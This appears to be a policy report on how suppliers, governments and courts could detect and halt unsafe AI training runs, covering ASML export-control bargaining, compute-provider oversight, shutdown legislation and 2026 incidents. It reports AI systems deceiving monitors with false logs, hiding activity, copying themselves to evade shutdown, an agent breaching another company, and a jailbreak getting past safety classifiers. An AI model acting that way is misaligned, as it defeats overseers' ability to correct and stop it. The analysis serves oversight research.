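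A compute provider that cuts off a developer loses rent until it finds another use for the chips, as SpaceX would if it dropped Anthropic. Its other customers may also start looking for suppliers that have never threatened to cut anyone off. In hardware, changing a product so that it no longer needs an unreliable supplier's part is called designing out. Some suppliers also own shares in the developer, and cutting it off would reduce the value of those shares.

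Other suppliers' responses affect how much both the developer and the departing supplier would lose from a withdrawal. If other suppliers would fill the gap, the developer's loss, L, is small, and the departing supplier gives up its income without stopping the run. If they would leave too, the developer has fewer alternatives and the first supplier loses less business to its competitors. Slack also reduces the developer's loss, and it makes the threat less believable because the developer knows the supplier would lose a lot of income without stopping the run.

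Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat believable when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up something it would forfeit by backing down, leave the target unsure what a rational threatener would do, or appear irrational. Binding itself would be easiest for a compute provider, which could, for example, sign a contract that suspends service automatically when a developer fails an audit. It could also delegate the decision to an auditor or regulator that gets no income from the developer. Slantchev warns that automatic responses can be triggered by mistake, and if a faulty audit shut down a month of training, the next provider would be reluctant to sign such a contract.

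A smaller threat is easier to believe. Slantchev describes a strategy of limited retaliation, in which the threatener inflicts harm in stages so that the target always has something left to protect. For example, a provider could withdraw a tenth of its chips each week. But a developer with spare capacity can absorb the first few cuts, and the training run may finish before the later ones slow it down.

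### How Washington and The Hague bargained over ASML

The best-documented bargaining over an AI chokepoint concerned the sale of ASML's machines to China. Although nobody was trying to stop an unsafe training run, the case is useful because the Netherlands controls something no other country can supply, and both governments knew it.

ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, print the most advanced chips. Its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which use 193-nanometre light, can make chips two or more generations behind the best. Nikon makes the only competing immersion machines.

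The Dutch government approved an export licence for EUV technology to China in 2018, according to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*. American officials lobbied against it, and in 2019 the Dutch government blocked the first sale at the last minute. Chinese manufacturers bought DUV machines instead, and by printing each layer in several passes they made more advanced chips than the machines were designed to produce. In 2022 the United States set out to stop this too.

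*Challenges to Chokepoints* describes what followed, based on interviews with senior officials from both governments by Dylan, a former policy lead at Britain's AI Security Institute.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts 11 types of its own chip-making equipment and urges allies to follow |
| January 2023 | President Biden raises DUV machines with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte; the two governments reach an unpublished deal |
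| June 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for ASML's three most advanced DUV immersion models |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands issues licences that let ASML keep shipping to China through January 2024 |
| October 2023 | The United States requires licences for two older models if the buyer will use them to make advanced chips |
| January 2024 | The Netherlands revokes licences for two of the newer models |
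| September 2024 | The Netherlands requires its own licences for the two older models, which ends the American requirement |
| December 2024 | The United States extends its control to ASML machines re-exported from other countries |

The American rules of October 2023 and December 2024 applied to machines that a Dutch company builds in the Netherlands. American export law usually covers a foreign product only if it contains more than a minimum share of American parts. The October 2023 rule lowered that minimum to zero for two models. The December 2024 controls used the foreign direct product rule, which lets the Commerce Department control goods made abroad with American technology or software.

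These rules can cover almost everything ASML builds. The company makes its EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, gets their light source from a subsidiary in San Diego, and has a large research site in Connecticut.

### What the former officials remembered

In November 2022 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told an interviewer that the United States couldn't simply impose changes "because the Americans need us too". Some later events seem to support her. The United States restricted its own companies first, and the official in charge, Alan Estevez, called this a "down payment" on what it wanted from its allies. The Dutch controls didn't come until five months after the deal, and ASML could still ship for a while afterwards. It sent 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of its sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to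 29 per cent in 2023. The American rule of October 2023 also helped The Hague, which could tell Beijing that it had no choice.

Dylan doubts that much of this was due to Dutch leverage. The two governments had agreed on the timetable in advance, so the delay was not a concession. The extra shipments surprised both governments, and the Dutch revoked the licences soon after the Americans found out about the shipments. Former officials from both countries indicated that without American pressure, the Netherlands wouldn't have restricted DUV machines when it did.

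The United States could have used the foreign direct product rule throughout. One former American official called it a "pistol on the table", and another said it would have been very easy to use. The officials said they held back mainly because President Biden had promised to rebuild alliances and wanted allies to cooperate willingly. They were also somewhat concerned that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American components. Several regretted not pushing harder or sooner.

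No former American official cited the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason for the delay. In the model's terms, the Netherlands could have inflicted an enormous L by withholding EUV machines from American chip companies and their suppliers, but Washington seems to have put p close to zero. A threat has no effect if nobody expects the holder to carry it out, however large the loss would be. Washington could have carried out its own threat with little harm to itself, and the Dutch believed it and mostly complied before Washington had to act.

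These are recollections, and former officials of a superpower may not like to say that they feared a small ally. The Dutch also never threatened to withhold EUV machines, so the case can't show how Washington would have reacted to a serious threat. But their control of a chokepoint didn't deter the United States from pressuring them. It may even have attracted the pressure, since Washington would have had little reason to coerce a country that made nothing it wanted to restrict.

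The Dutch government and ASML didn't always act together. The government hadn't realised how many machines ASML was shipping, and when Washington complained, ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, blamed the government, according to one American official. *Managing dual use technology in an era of great power competition* argues that cooperation between the two improved over time and served both Dutch prosperity and security. Domino Theory's *Dutch aim to create strategic autonomy with chip gear export controls* describes the controls of September 2024 as an attempt to regain some independence, because ASML no longer had to ask Washington for licences on the two older models. That independence was mostly formal, since the Dutch rules now imposed the same requirements as the American ones had.

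### A threat with a deadline

The United States may soon make a more explicit threat. The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban the sale of DUV immersion machines to anyone in China. It would also restrict spare parts and maintenance for machines that five Chinese companies already have. As introduced, it would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington extended the foreign direct product rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. By December the period had grown to eight months, and Congress was about to decide whether to add the act to the annual defence bill, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

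This is close to what Slantchev recommends. The threat has a deadline, and Congress would reduce the Commerce Department's discretion to grant exceptions, so the president could tell the Dutch that the decision was not his.

The Netherlands would lose a good deal. ASML's finance chief warned that a full ban on servicing machines in China could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). The Dutch government told Politico that the US bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026).

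But the Dutch government sent a trade delegation to lobby against the bill instead of applying pressure of its own, as Casteels (2026) notes in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*. The Biden administration's affection for alliances can't explain this, because that administration is gone. The Dutch are still unwilling to use their chokepoint against the United States, even when Congress threatens their most valuable company.

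### Three conditions for leverage

Dylan concludes that a middle power, meaning a state with some important industries but far less power than the United States or China, must meet three conditions for its threat to withhold support to work. It must control something the leading power can't easily replace. Withholding it must harm the leading power more than the middle power. And the middle power must be able to withstand the leading power's retaliation for long enough, whether in the same supply chain or in areas such as finance and defence.

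The Netherlands meets the first condition but probably fails the second, because an embargo would wreck ASML's business. Dylan describes the result as mutual destruction at best. The country also falls far short of the third condition, and one former official found it hard to imagine the Dutch winning a series of reprisals.

A threat does not, however, have to hurt the target more than the threatener, and Slantchev calls the belief that it must a profound misunderstanding. Each side compares the losses from its own options. He illustrates this with a simplified Cuban missile crisis in which the United States would lose 10 points in a war and the Soviet Union 5. The United States would lose 15 by failing to respond to a direct challenge, so it would fight, and the Soviet leaders know this. They would lose only 2 by backing down, so they back down, even though war would have hurt the United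 States twice as much.

A better condition would require that the developer, or the government protecting it, lose more by resisting than by complying, and that the supplier prefer carrying out the threat to giving in. The Netherlands had no reason to ruin ASML to sell more DUV machines to China. A government that believed a training run could kill many of its citizens might reasonably accept such a loss. It would still have to convince Washington that it believed this, and Washington might see public warnings alone as bargaining.

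Withstanding retaliation may be the harder obstacle, because an embargo on new EUV machines would take years to have much effect. ASML could act faster by refusing to maintain the machines it has already sold. IO+ reports that without maintenance, yields at Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months. If TSMC's machines deteriorated at a similar rate, the Netherlands would have to endure more than a year of American retaliation before chip production suffered, and longer before any developer ran short of chips, by which time a training run already under way would have finished.

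### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea could apply pressure faster by withholding the high-bandwidth memory that SK Hynix and Samsung make. Production of new AI chips would fall once existing stocks of memory ran out. Micron, their American competitor, could eventually expand, but memory was already scarce in late 2025, so Micron couldn't soon replace both firms. South Korea therefore meets the first condition, at least for a few years.

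South Korea would struggle with American retaliation if it withheld memory chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists ways Washington might respond to a group of countries that merely tried to build some AI capacity of their own. It could attach conditions to licences for advanced chips, tighten the rules on cloud contracts, invoke an American trade law covering semiconductors, or use security relationships to discourage countries from taking part. A memory embargo would presumably provoke a stronger response. South Korea buys its AI processors from American companies and depends on American troops to deter North Korea.

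Taiwan is the hardest supplier to replace, but it is perhaps also the most vulnerable to retaliation. Other companies would need years to match TSMC's factories. But Taiwan relies on American weapons, and on the hope of American help, to deter an invasion by China, and TSMC needs American equipment and software. Taiwan would be risking its survival to stop a training run, so few people in Washington would believe a threat to withhold chips unless Taiwan's leaders thought the run was just as dangerous to them.

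Neither country could do much about chips it had already helped to supply, so the best time to make such a threat is before a developer commits to a training run that needs new chips.

### Whether chokepoints are still worth holding

Many European writers and think tanks still think chokepoints are worth having. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) say ASML gives Europe great leverage. Chatham House, the London think tank, recommends that suitable countries concentrate on one or two steps in the AI supply chain and trade what they make for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or compute. TBI's *Technological Chokepoints* warns that countries trying to make everything themselves may become more resilient but will miss chances to gain real influence. Dylan, though sceptical, accepts that ASML brings the Netherlands a great deal of money.

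These benefits don't require anyone to carry out a threat, and most of them concern access to AI. A country with an indispensable industry gets invited to negotiations, and others have reason not to cut it off. Brookings similarly argues that mutual dependence gives both sides a reason for restraint, though it thinks Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use the lithography machines, materials and memory they supply to apply pressure. This is deterrence, which Slantchev considers easier for a threat to achieve. It protects a country from a specific hostile act but does little to stop an American company from training a model.

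Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, argue that Europe has leverage because the United States needs Dutch cooperation to keep lithography machines out of China. Casteels replies that they confuse Europe with the Netherlands. Export control is a national power under EU law, and the United States prefers to deal with one government at a time. He adds that the United States has far more alternatives to Dutch consent than the Netherlands has to American markets and components.

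The blogger guywj, in *The Limits of Leverage*, compares a chokepoint to a bee's sting, which can be used only once. ASML sells about forty of its most advanced machines a year to customers in a handful of countries, and it stays ahead partly by working closely with them, so an embargo would damage its technology as well as its sales. A government that forces a company to join an embargo may also discourage other companies from setting up in its country. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* similarly warns that leverage over AI supply in general may lose its value after a single use, or even a single threat, because providers diversify.

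A supplier can withhold support more than once, but each time gives the target more reason to find a replacement. China's response to export controls supports this. Local suppliers' share of the chip-making equipment sold in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to a estimate by the broker Bernstein cited in Hindustan Times. ORF Middle East's *ASML bottleneck* notes that China had built a prototype EUV machine by December 2025, though it was not commercially viable. But after seven years of restrictions, a long time in AI development, China still can't buy or build a working substitute for ASML's best machines.

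A stronger reply to the sceptics is that middle powers should act together. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj proposes that allies pool their chokepoints to bargain for access to frontier AI. The proposal that bears most directly on unsafe training is in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, which argues that middle powers can't compete in a race to build AI far more capable than humans. They could ally with a superpower and hope that it avoids catastrophe and respects their independence afterwards, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". It argues that most of them would do better to deter anyone from building such a system.

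The model shows why a coalition could help. Suppose the developer in the example has three suppliers, and losing any one of them would cost it only $2 billion because it could use the other two. No supplier acting alone could make the developer give up a run worth $3 billion, even if the developer fully believed the threat. If all three withdrew at once, the developer would have no alternative supplier and might lose $12 billion. A joint threat would therefore work if the developer thought the chance of the suppliers carrying it out was just over one quarter.

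However, the coalition must stay united. If the plan needs all three members and each decides independently, each must be at least 63 per cent likely to follow through for the combined probability to reach a quarter. If one member were only 20 per cent likely to act, the combined probability would be below a quarter even if the other two were certain to act. In practice their decisions would affect one another, and a member that saw another wavering would have good reason to make its own deal.

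Washington could encourage that by offering one member an exemption, and it may object to the coalition itself. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August 2026. The letter concerns Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains whose members include Japan, South Korea and the EU. According to the draft, recipients can't combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send it.

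## Whether outsiders can see unsafe training and stop it in time

A supplier willing to cut off a developer must still identify an unsafe training run in time to interrupt it. Compute providers are in the best position to do this because the run takes place on their machines, but they can measure its size far more easily than its danger.

### What a compute provider knows

Cloud companies know how fast each type of chip is, and their billing records show how many chips a customer uses and for how long. The run described earlier, with ten thousand chips working for 100 days, would appear on the bill as 24 million chip-hours. From that and an estimate of how hard the chips were working, the provider could calculate that the run would total about 3.5 × 10^25 operations and would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 on day 29.

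The provider can probably also tell training from inference. Training keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and makes them exchange data constantly, while the inference load rises and falls with customer demand. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that providers could use these differences to classify large jobs from technical data that most of them already collect, without reading anything confidential. They caution that the methods would have to work even when customers disguise their jobs.

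A provider can't find out much more without the developer's code and data. For example, according to Heim and colleagues, it can't tell what kind of data the developer is training on or whether the developer has run a particular safety test. Two training runs of the same size could have identical bills even if one produced a model expert at breaking into computer networks and the other produced a harmless one.

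A customer could also hide the size of a run by splitting it between providers. If four companies each supplied a quarter of the chips in the example, each would record about 8.6 × 10^24 operations and none would see the run cross the threshold. Training across several companies' data centres is still awkward, but the distributed methods that Barnett describes would make it easier.

### Four jobs for the companies that rent out chips

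Heim and colleagues want governments to use compute providers as intermediaries with four roles. Governments already use airlines and banks in a similar way. Airlines keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to let some people board, and banks do something similar to prevent money laundering.

As a securer, a compute provider would protect models and data from theft. A training run can be unsafe because the developer can't secure the resulting model, so this protection would make training safer without stopping it. As a record keeper, the provider would log how much compute each customer used, which would help a government notice unreported training and help investigators after an accident.

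As a verifier, the provider would check who its customers were and whether their activities matched what they had reported. For example, it might confirm that a developer had told the government about a training run above the legal threshold. As an enforcer, it would refuse or restrict compute for customers that broke the rules. Heim and colleagues also imagine providers disabling an AI system that was spreading like a computer worm.

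Only enforcement can halt a run, and enforcement depends on verification. With today's methods, a provider could enforce a rule such as "no run above 10^25 operations without a licence", because it can measure the operations and check the licence. It could enforce "no run that fails a safety test" only if somebody else supplied the test result.

The scheme also works less well for Google and other developers that own their data centres. Heim and colleagues say that a company shouldn't escape the rules by treating its training as internal use. That closes a legal loophole, but one department would then be keeping records on another, without the separate bills and lawyers that an outside cloud provider has. A regulator would have to check those records itself.

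### The rise and fall of the know-your-customer rules

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out the most developed plan for verification. "Know your customer" is a standard that requires banks to establish who their clients are. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips.

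Under the proposed scheme, the US government would set a threshold for total computing operations and revise it as training became more efficient. Providers would identify customers above the threshold, keep records, look for fraud and report customers that matched a high-risk profile. They would also have to cooperate with one another to catch customers who split their work among providers. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and could require providers to deny access to some customers.

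Egan and Heim prefer know-your-customer rules for cloud providers to relying on chip export controls alone, because a provider can end a customer's access at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip once it has left the country. They also suggest that companies using their own chips might have to keep records like those the rules would require of cloud providers.

The US government adopted part of the idea. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those training highly capable models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, each report would have disclosed the existence of the training run and the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers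 and IP addresses.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The proposed rule kept part of its legal basis because it also drew on an order from Trump's first term, but Lu still described it as a draft in autumn 2025. The remote-access rule of November 2026 brings back a little of the idea but gives nobody a reason to ask whether the training is safe.

The draft rule would have done little about unsafe training even if it had taken effect. It covered only foreign customers, so a provider would have had nothing to report about OpenAI or Anthropic. It also applied to models that could help people carry out cyberattacks or spread misinformation, not to models that might escape control. And it didn't specify how anyone would determine that an unfinished model had such capabilities, which a cloud company normally can't see.

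### How much the American constitution lets a government see

Lu, a recent Stanford law graduate, argues that an American law requiring providers to inspect their customers' work could violate two parts of the constitution.

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't normally restrict a private company, but a court may treat the company as the government's agent if it has no reason of its own to search. A cloud company has such a reason when it monitors its network for fraud, but it may have none when it opens a customer's training data only because a regulator demands it.

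Under the third-party doctrine, American courts also hold that people lose much of their protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. Lu thinks this would probably let the government obtain figures on chip use, but she doubts that it would apply to encrypted material. Microsoft and Amazon let customers keep their own encryption keys, and they and Google offer "confidential computing", which runs the work inside a protected part of the hardware that the cloud company can't read. A customer that uses these protections has a good claim to have expected privacy. The cloud company's terms of service might override that claim, but only if they were clear and specific about the access.

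The First Amendment protects the freedom not to speak. Lu expects courts to allow a law that makes providers report routine facts, such as how long a customer's training lasted. A duty to give an opinion on whether the model is dangerous would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge. She thinks forcing a provider to write decryption software would probably be unconstitutional, because courts have treated computer code as speech.

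These are predictions about how judges would rule, and a judge who believed that a training run threatened many lives might well find a search reasonable. They also concern only what the American government may compel. A cloud company could require inspections in its own contracts, and a host state elsewhere would follow its own constitution. Lu's distinction still matters for the design of a law, because the legally safest thing for the government to demand is information about a run's size, which the provider already has. Information about whether the run is dangerous would have to come from the developer or from someone the developer had let in.

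### What evidence an outsider would need during a run

The evidence an outsider needs depends on which kind of unsafe training it suspects. If it suspects that the developer is ignoring stated requirements, it needs to know which tests the developer promised to run, at which points in training, and what the results were. It also needs proof that the developer tested the model now in training and not an earlier or weaker one.

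If the complaint is that the developer may lose control of the model, outsiders still need test results, but the results are harder to interpret. An evaluator can test a saved copy of the weights without stopping the run. The evaluator might check whether the model can break into other computers, hides what it is doing, or has gained abilities faster than the developer forecast. A model that does well on day 30 may do badly on day 90, so the tests would have to continue throughout the run.

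The developer's own staff see this evidence first, but their employer has billions of dollars at stake. Anthropic has said it will accept independent evaluators working inside the company. Such evaluators would be more credible if they could publish a warning or pass it to the host without the company's approval. Employees could also warn outsiders. A bill to protect AI whistleblowers went to a House committee in May 2025, but the committee had not begun to amend and vote on it by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

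Compute providers may eventually help with part of this. Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing, which prevents a cloud company from reading a customer's work, could also let the customer prove selected facts about that work. A developer might show that it had run a certain test on a certain copy of the weights without revealing the test or the weights. The method needs more research, and it would prove only that the test took place. Someone would still have to decide whether the test was a good one and what score should stop the run.

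### Why cutting the power is harder than it sounds

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, Brown University, October 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to a dangerous AI system fast enough.

The study concerns deployed models, so only some of its findings apply to training. Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous system because they thought officials might disregard legal obstacles in a catastrophic emergency. In their scenario, a mid-sized company licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The original developer has no control over the adapted system or its hardware.

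Over several weeks the system gains access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates login credentials that nobody has fully listed and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. Meanwhile it gives the company false logs, so the company's own monitoring shows nothing wrong.

Colgan and colleagues place cutting the power at the end of a series of six responses, because it is the costliest and least precise.

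| Response | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | Developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Voluntary disconnection from networks and accounts | Developer, cloud provider | The system has credentials that nobody knows about |
| Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
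| Shutting down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Compulsory disconnection from the internet | Internet carriers and exchanges, data centre operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

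The early responses could all fail together. A capable system might deceive the people who would order a shutdown or interfere with the computers that would carry it out. Colgan and colleagues object to treating such a joint failure as very bad luck, since a hostile system would try to cause it.

They identify five problems that could undermine an order to cut the power. These include that officials may struggle to find the machines running the system, that the site may have backup power, and that officials may be unsure about the law and which institution should act. They add that cutting the power is unlikely to work at all against a system that can copy itself to other computers faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

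A frontier training run would be much easier to find than a finished model, because it needs a large site that many people know about. But disconnecting the site from the internet might not stop the training, since chips in the same building can keep exchanging data over the internal network. Backup power would be as much of an obstacle to a shutdown as it is with a finished model.

Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Virginia has had several such disturbances. About 70 data centres there switched to backup power in July 2024 when a high-voltage line failed, and about 40 did so in February 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced by the blogger alchristie in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*. Many data centres are designed to disconnect from the grid automatically when they detect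 a fault and reconnect when the supply is stable.

In each case the grid lost less than 2,000 megawatts of demand, and the regional operator, PJM, had to cut supply quickly to match. Mike Bryson, a senior PJM official, said the losses caused concern but no emergency, and wondered what would happen at 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts. In July 2026 a fault in Ashburn, Virginia, removed more than 3,000 megawatts of demand almost instantly, according to pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026).

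A government that disconnected many data centres at once could therefore destabilise the grid while the chips kept working. Disconnecting a single site would be less risky. OpenAI's Abilene site, at its late-2025 size, would have been less than a tenth of what the grid lost in July 2026.

Officials also see backup power as a way to protect other customers' supply. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports that a federal emergency order in October 2026 authorised a power distributor to direct large customers to switch to their backup supplies to prevent blackouts. Moving a data centre off the grid this way helps households but does not stop its computers. To stop them, the authorities would also have to shut down the generators or wait for them to run out of fuel. A site such as Colossus, which has its own gas turbines, could keep running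 for as long as it received gas.

If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic option is to go to court. They consider disconnecting the data centre from the grid a weak fallback at best. A court could order the data centre's operator, which controls both the generators and the servers, to shut the machines down. This seems right for training runs too, with the added advantage that the developer and its landlord are usually companies that a court can identify and punish. The difficulty is persuading a judge in time when only the developer may have the evidence.

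### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

A bill in the US Congress would give the government a more direct power. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their own systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it.

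The bill applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting affiliates' revenue. The company must be able to stop the system from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down completely.

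The Secretary can issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Such incidents include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The response must be proportionate, so an order might only slow the system down.

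A company that receives an order must carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating data, and confirm that it has complied. Officials then check compliance through an audit or inspection. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. A request to reconsider doesn't suspend the order, and it fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days.

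This procedure is fast for a model already in service but poorly suited to training. The shutdown abilities the bill requires concern running a model and giving people access to it. A new model still in training has no customers and has earned nothing. The Secretary must also wait for an incident, and incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count.

That exception might have excluded the event that prompted the bill. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach began during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast. The bill requires red-teaming to take place in a controlled environment, so an attack on another company is arguably no longer structured testing, but the text is unclear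 on this point.

The bill might allow a determined Secretary to restrict training. Under the bill, an order "may include" the listed actions, which suggests that others are possible, and the Secretary must update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. If a released model caused an incident, the Secretary could perhaps order its developer to stop training the successor, though the developer would surely challenge that order in court.

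The developer might also prefer to defy an emergency order and pay the penalty, which is at most $20 million a day. Over the last 71 days of the 100-day run, that would come to at most $1.42 billion, less than half the $3 billion that the disputed run was worth to the developer in the earlier bargaining example. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, which would bring the matter back to the courts.

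The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. He was also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which might do more to produce the evidence a halt requires. In September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track another shutdown bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

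Critics disagree about what such proposals lack. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. Colgan and colleagues think existing proposals already focus on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. Lieu's bill is fairly clear about who decides, but it leaves the shutdown itself to the company, which works only if the company is willing and still controls its system.

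A shutdown order would also affect customers who had done nothing wrong. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio told ITPro that suddenly withdrawing a model could disrupt their work. Halting a model in training would avoid most of this harm, because no outside business depends on it yet. This is a good reason to extend a power like Lieu's to training, provided officials could get the evidence.

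### How quickly each lever works

Suppose the provider in the earlier example reports the run when it passes 10^25 operations on day 29, and an outsider decides the same day that it must stop. The developer needs another 71 days to finish.

| Lever | Main cause of delay | Likely effect on the run |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate suspension under the contract | Establishing that the developer broke a condition | Stops work on that provider's chips the same day |
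| Ending the contract on 90 days' notice | The notice period, which ends on day 119 | None; the run finishes first |
| Court order | Evidence, hearings and appeals | Stops the run if a judge acts within weeks |
| Refusing an export licence | Chips already installed keep working | Little or none |
| Cutting grid power | Legal authority, then backup power | Uncertain; a site with its own power may continue |

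The compute provider can act fastest, by shutting off the developer's access to its chips, but its contract may not allow this. Some agreements require months of notice, and a provider that cuts off a customer without good grounds could owe enormous damages. A clause that permits immediate suspension after a failed safety test would remove most of the delay. The developer could still continue training on other chips if it had enough spare capacity.

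Courts vary greatly in how quickly they act. An American judge can issue a temporary order within days or hours if the applicant shows that serious harm is imminent. A contested case takes longer. The Dutch appeal over F-35 parts produced an order about two months after the first judgment, and the government then had seven days to comply. At that pace, a case that began on day 29 would stop the run at about day 96, when the model would be almost fully trained.

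A government can refuse or revoke an export licence quickly because existing law already gives officials that power. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter about Anthropic's models showed how fast they can act. A licence to train, which the United States does not have, would be a stronger tool because suspending it would make the training run itself unlawful.

Electricity can be cut almost instantly, but the legal process for doing so is slow. If a government managed to cut both the grid supply and the generators, the chips would stop, although the developer would keep its saved weights and could resume training elsewhere.

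Much of the delay comes from starting the reporting process on day 29. A customer that needs ten thousand chips for 100 days has to reserve them in advance, so a rule could require the provider to report the reservation instead of the finished computation. The outsider and the developer could then agree on tests and grounds for suspension before training began. The outsider would still know nothing about the model's behaviour, but it would have the right to find out and the means to act on a bad result.

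## What the US government stopped at AI developers in 2026

In June 2026 the US government used an existing law to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models in a single evening. But both models were already finished, and the order concerned who could use them. In the known halts to training that year, developers paused some of their own work after their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

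### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's first dispute with the government that year was over a demand to loosen its restrictions on how customers use its models. The company had long barred their use for mass surveillance of American citizens or for fully autonomous weapons. It refused to lift those limits for the Pentagon, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). After contract talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved in March to designate the company a supply-chain risk, as Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. *Fable's Return and Fallout* dates the designation to February and reports that it barred the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products.

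The Pentagon also threatened to cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In the earlier bargaining model, that was a small loss for Anthropic, which had revenue of nearly $47 billion a year, although losing the Pentagon's contractors as customers could have cost it more. Anthropic kept its limits and sued, and the case was still open at the end of June. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the company's return was not up for discussion, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026).

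Some people sided with the government. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told DW that Anthropic was claiming the functions of a government for itself. But a state can also use its leverage to remove a developer's safety limits, which is a problem for anyone who relies on states to make training safer. In this dispute, the US government tried to do that about three months before it imposed any limits of its own.

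### Three days from release to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert, so Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests to it that looked like hacking.

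A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme in which developers could show powerful models to the government up to 30 days before release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had tested Fable's safeguards with US officials and Britain's AI Security Institute before the launch.

The warning came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and is one of its main hosts. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Reuters' *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown* cites one unnamed person as saying that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials that week. Amazon would not confirm this. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*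 (2026) reports that CNN learned Amazon was the "trusted partner" the government credited with finding the jailbreak.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, later played down Amazon's part. He told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for such assessments. Amazon's report evidently brought the problem to the government's attention, but how much officials relied on it is unclear.

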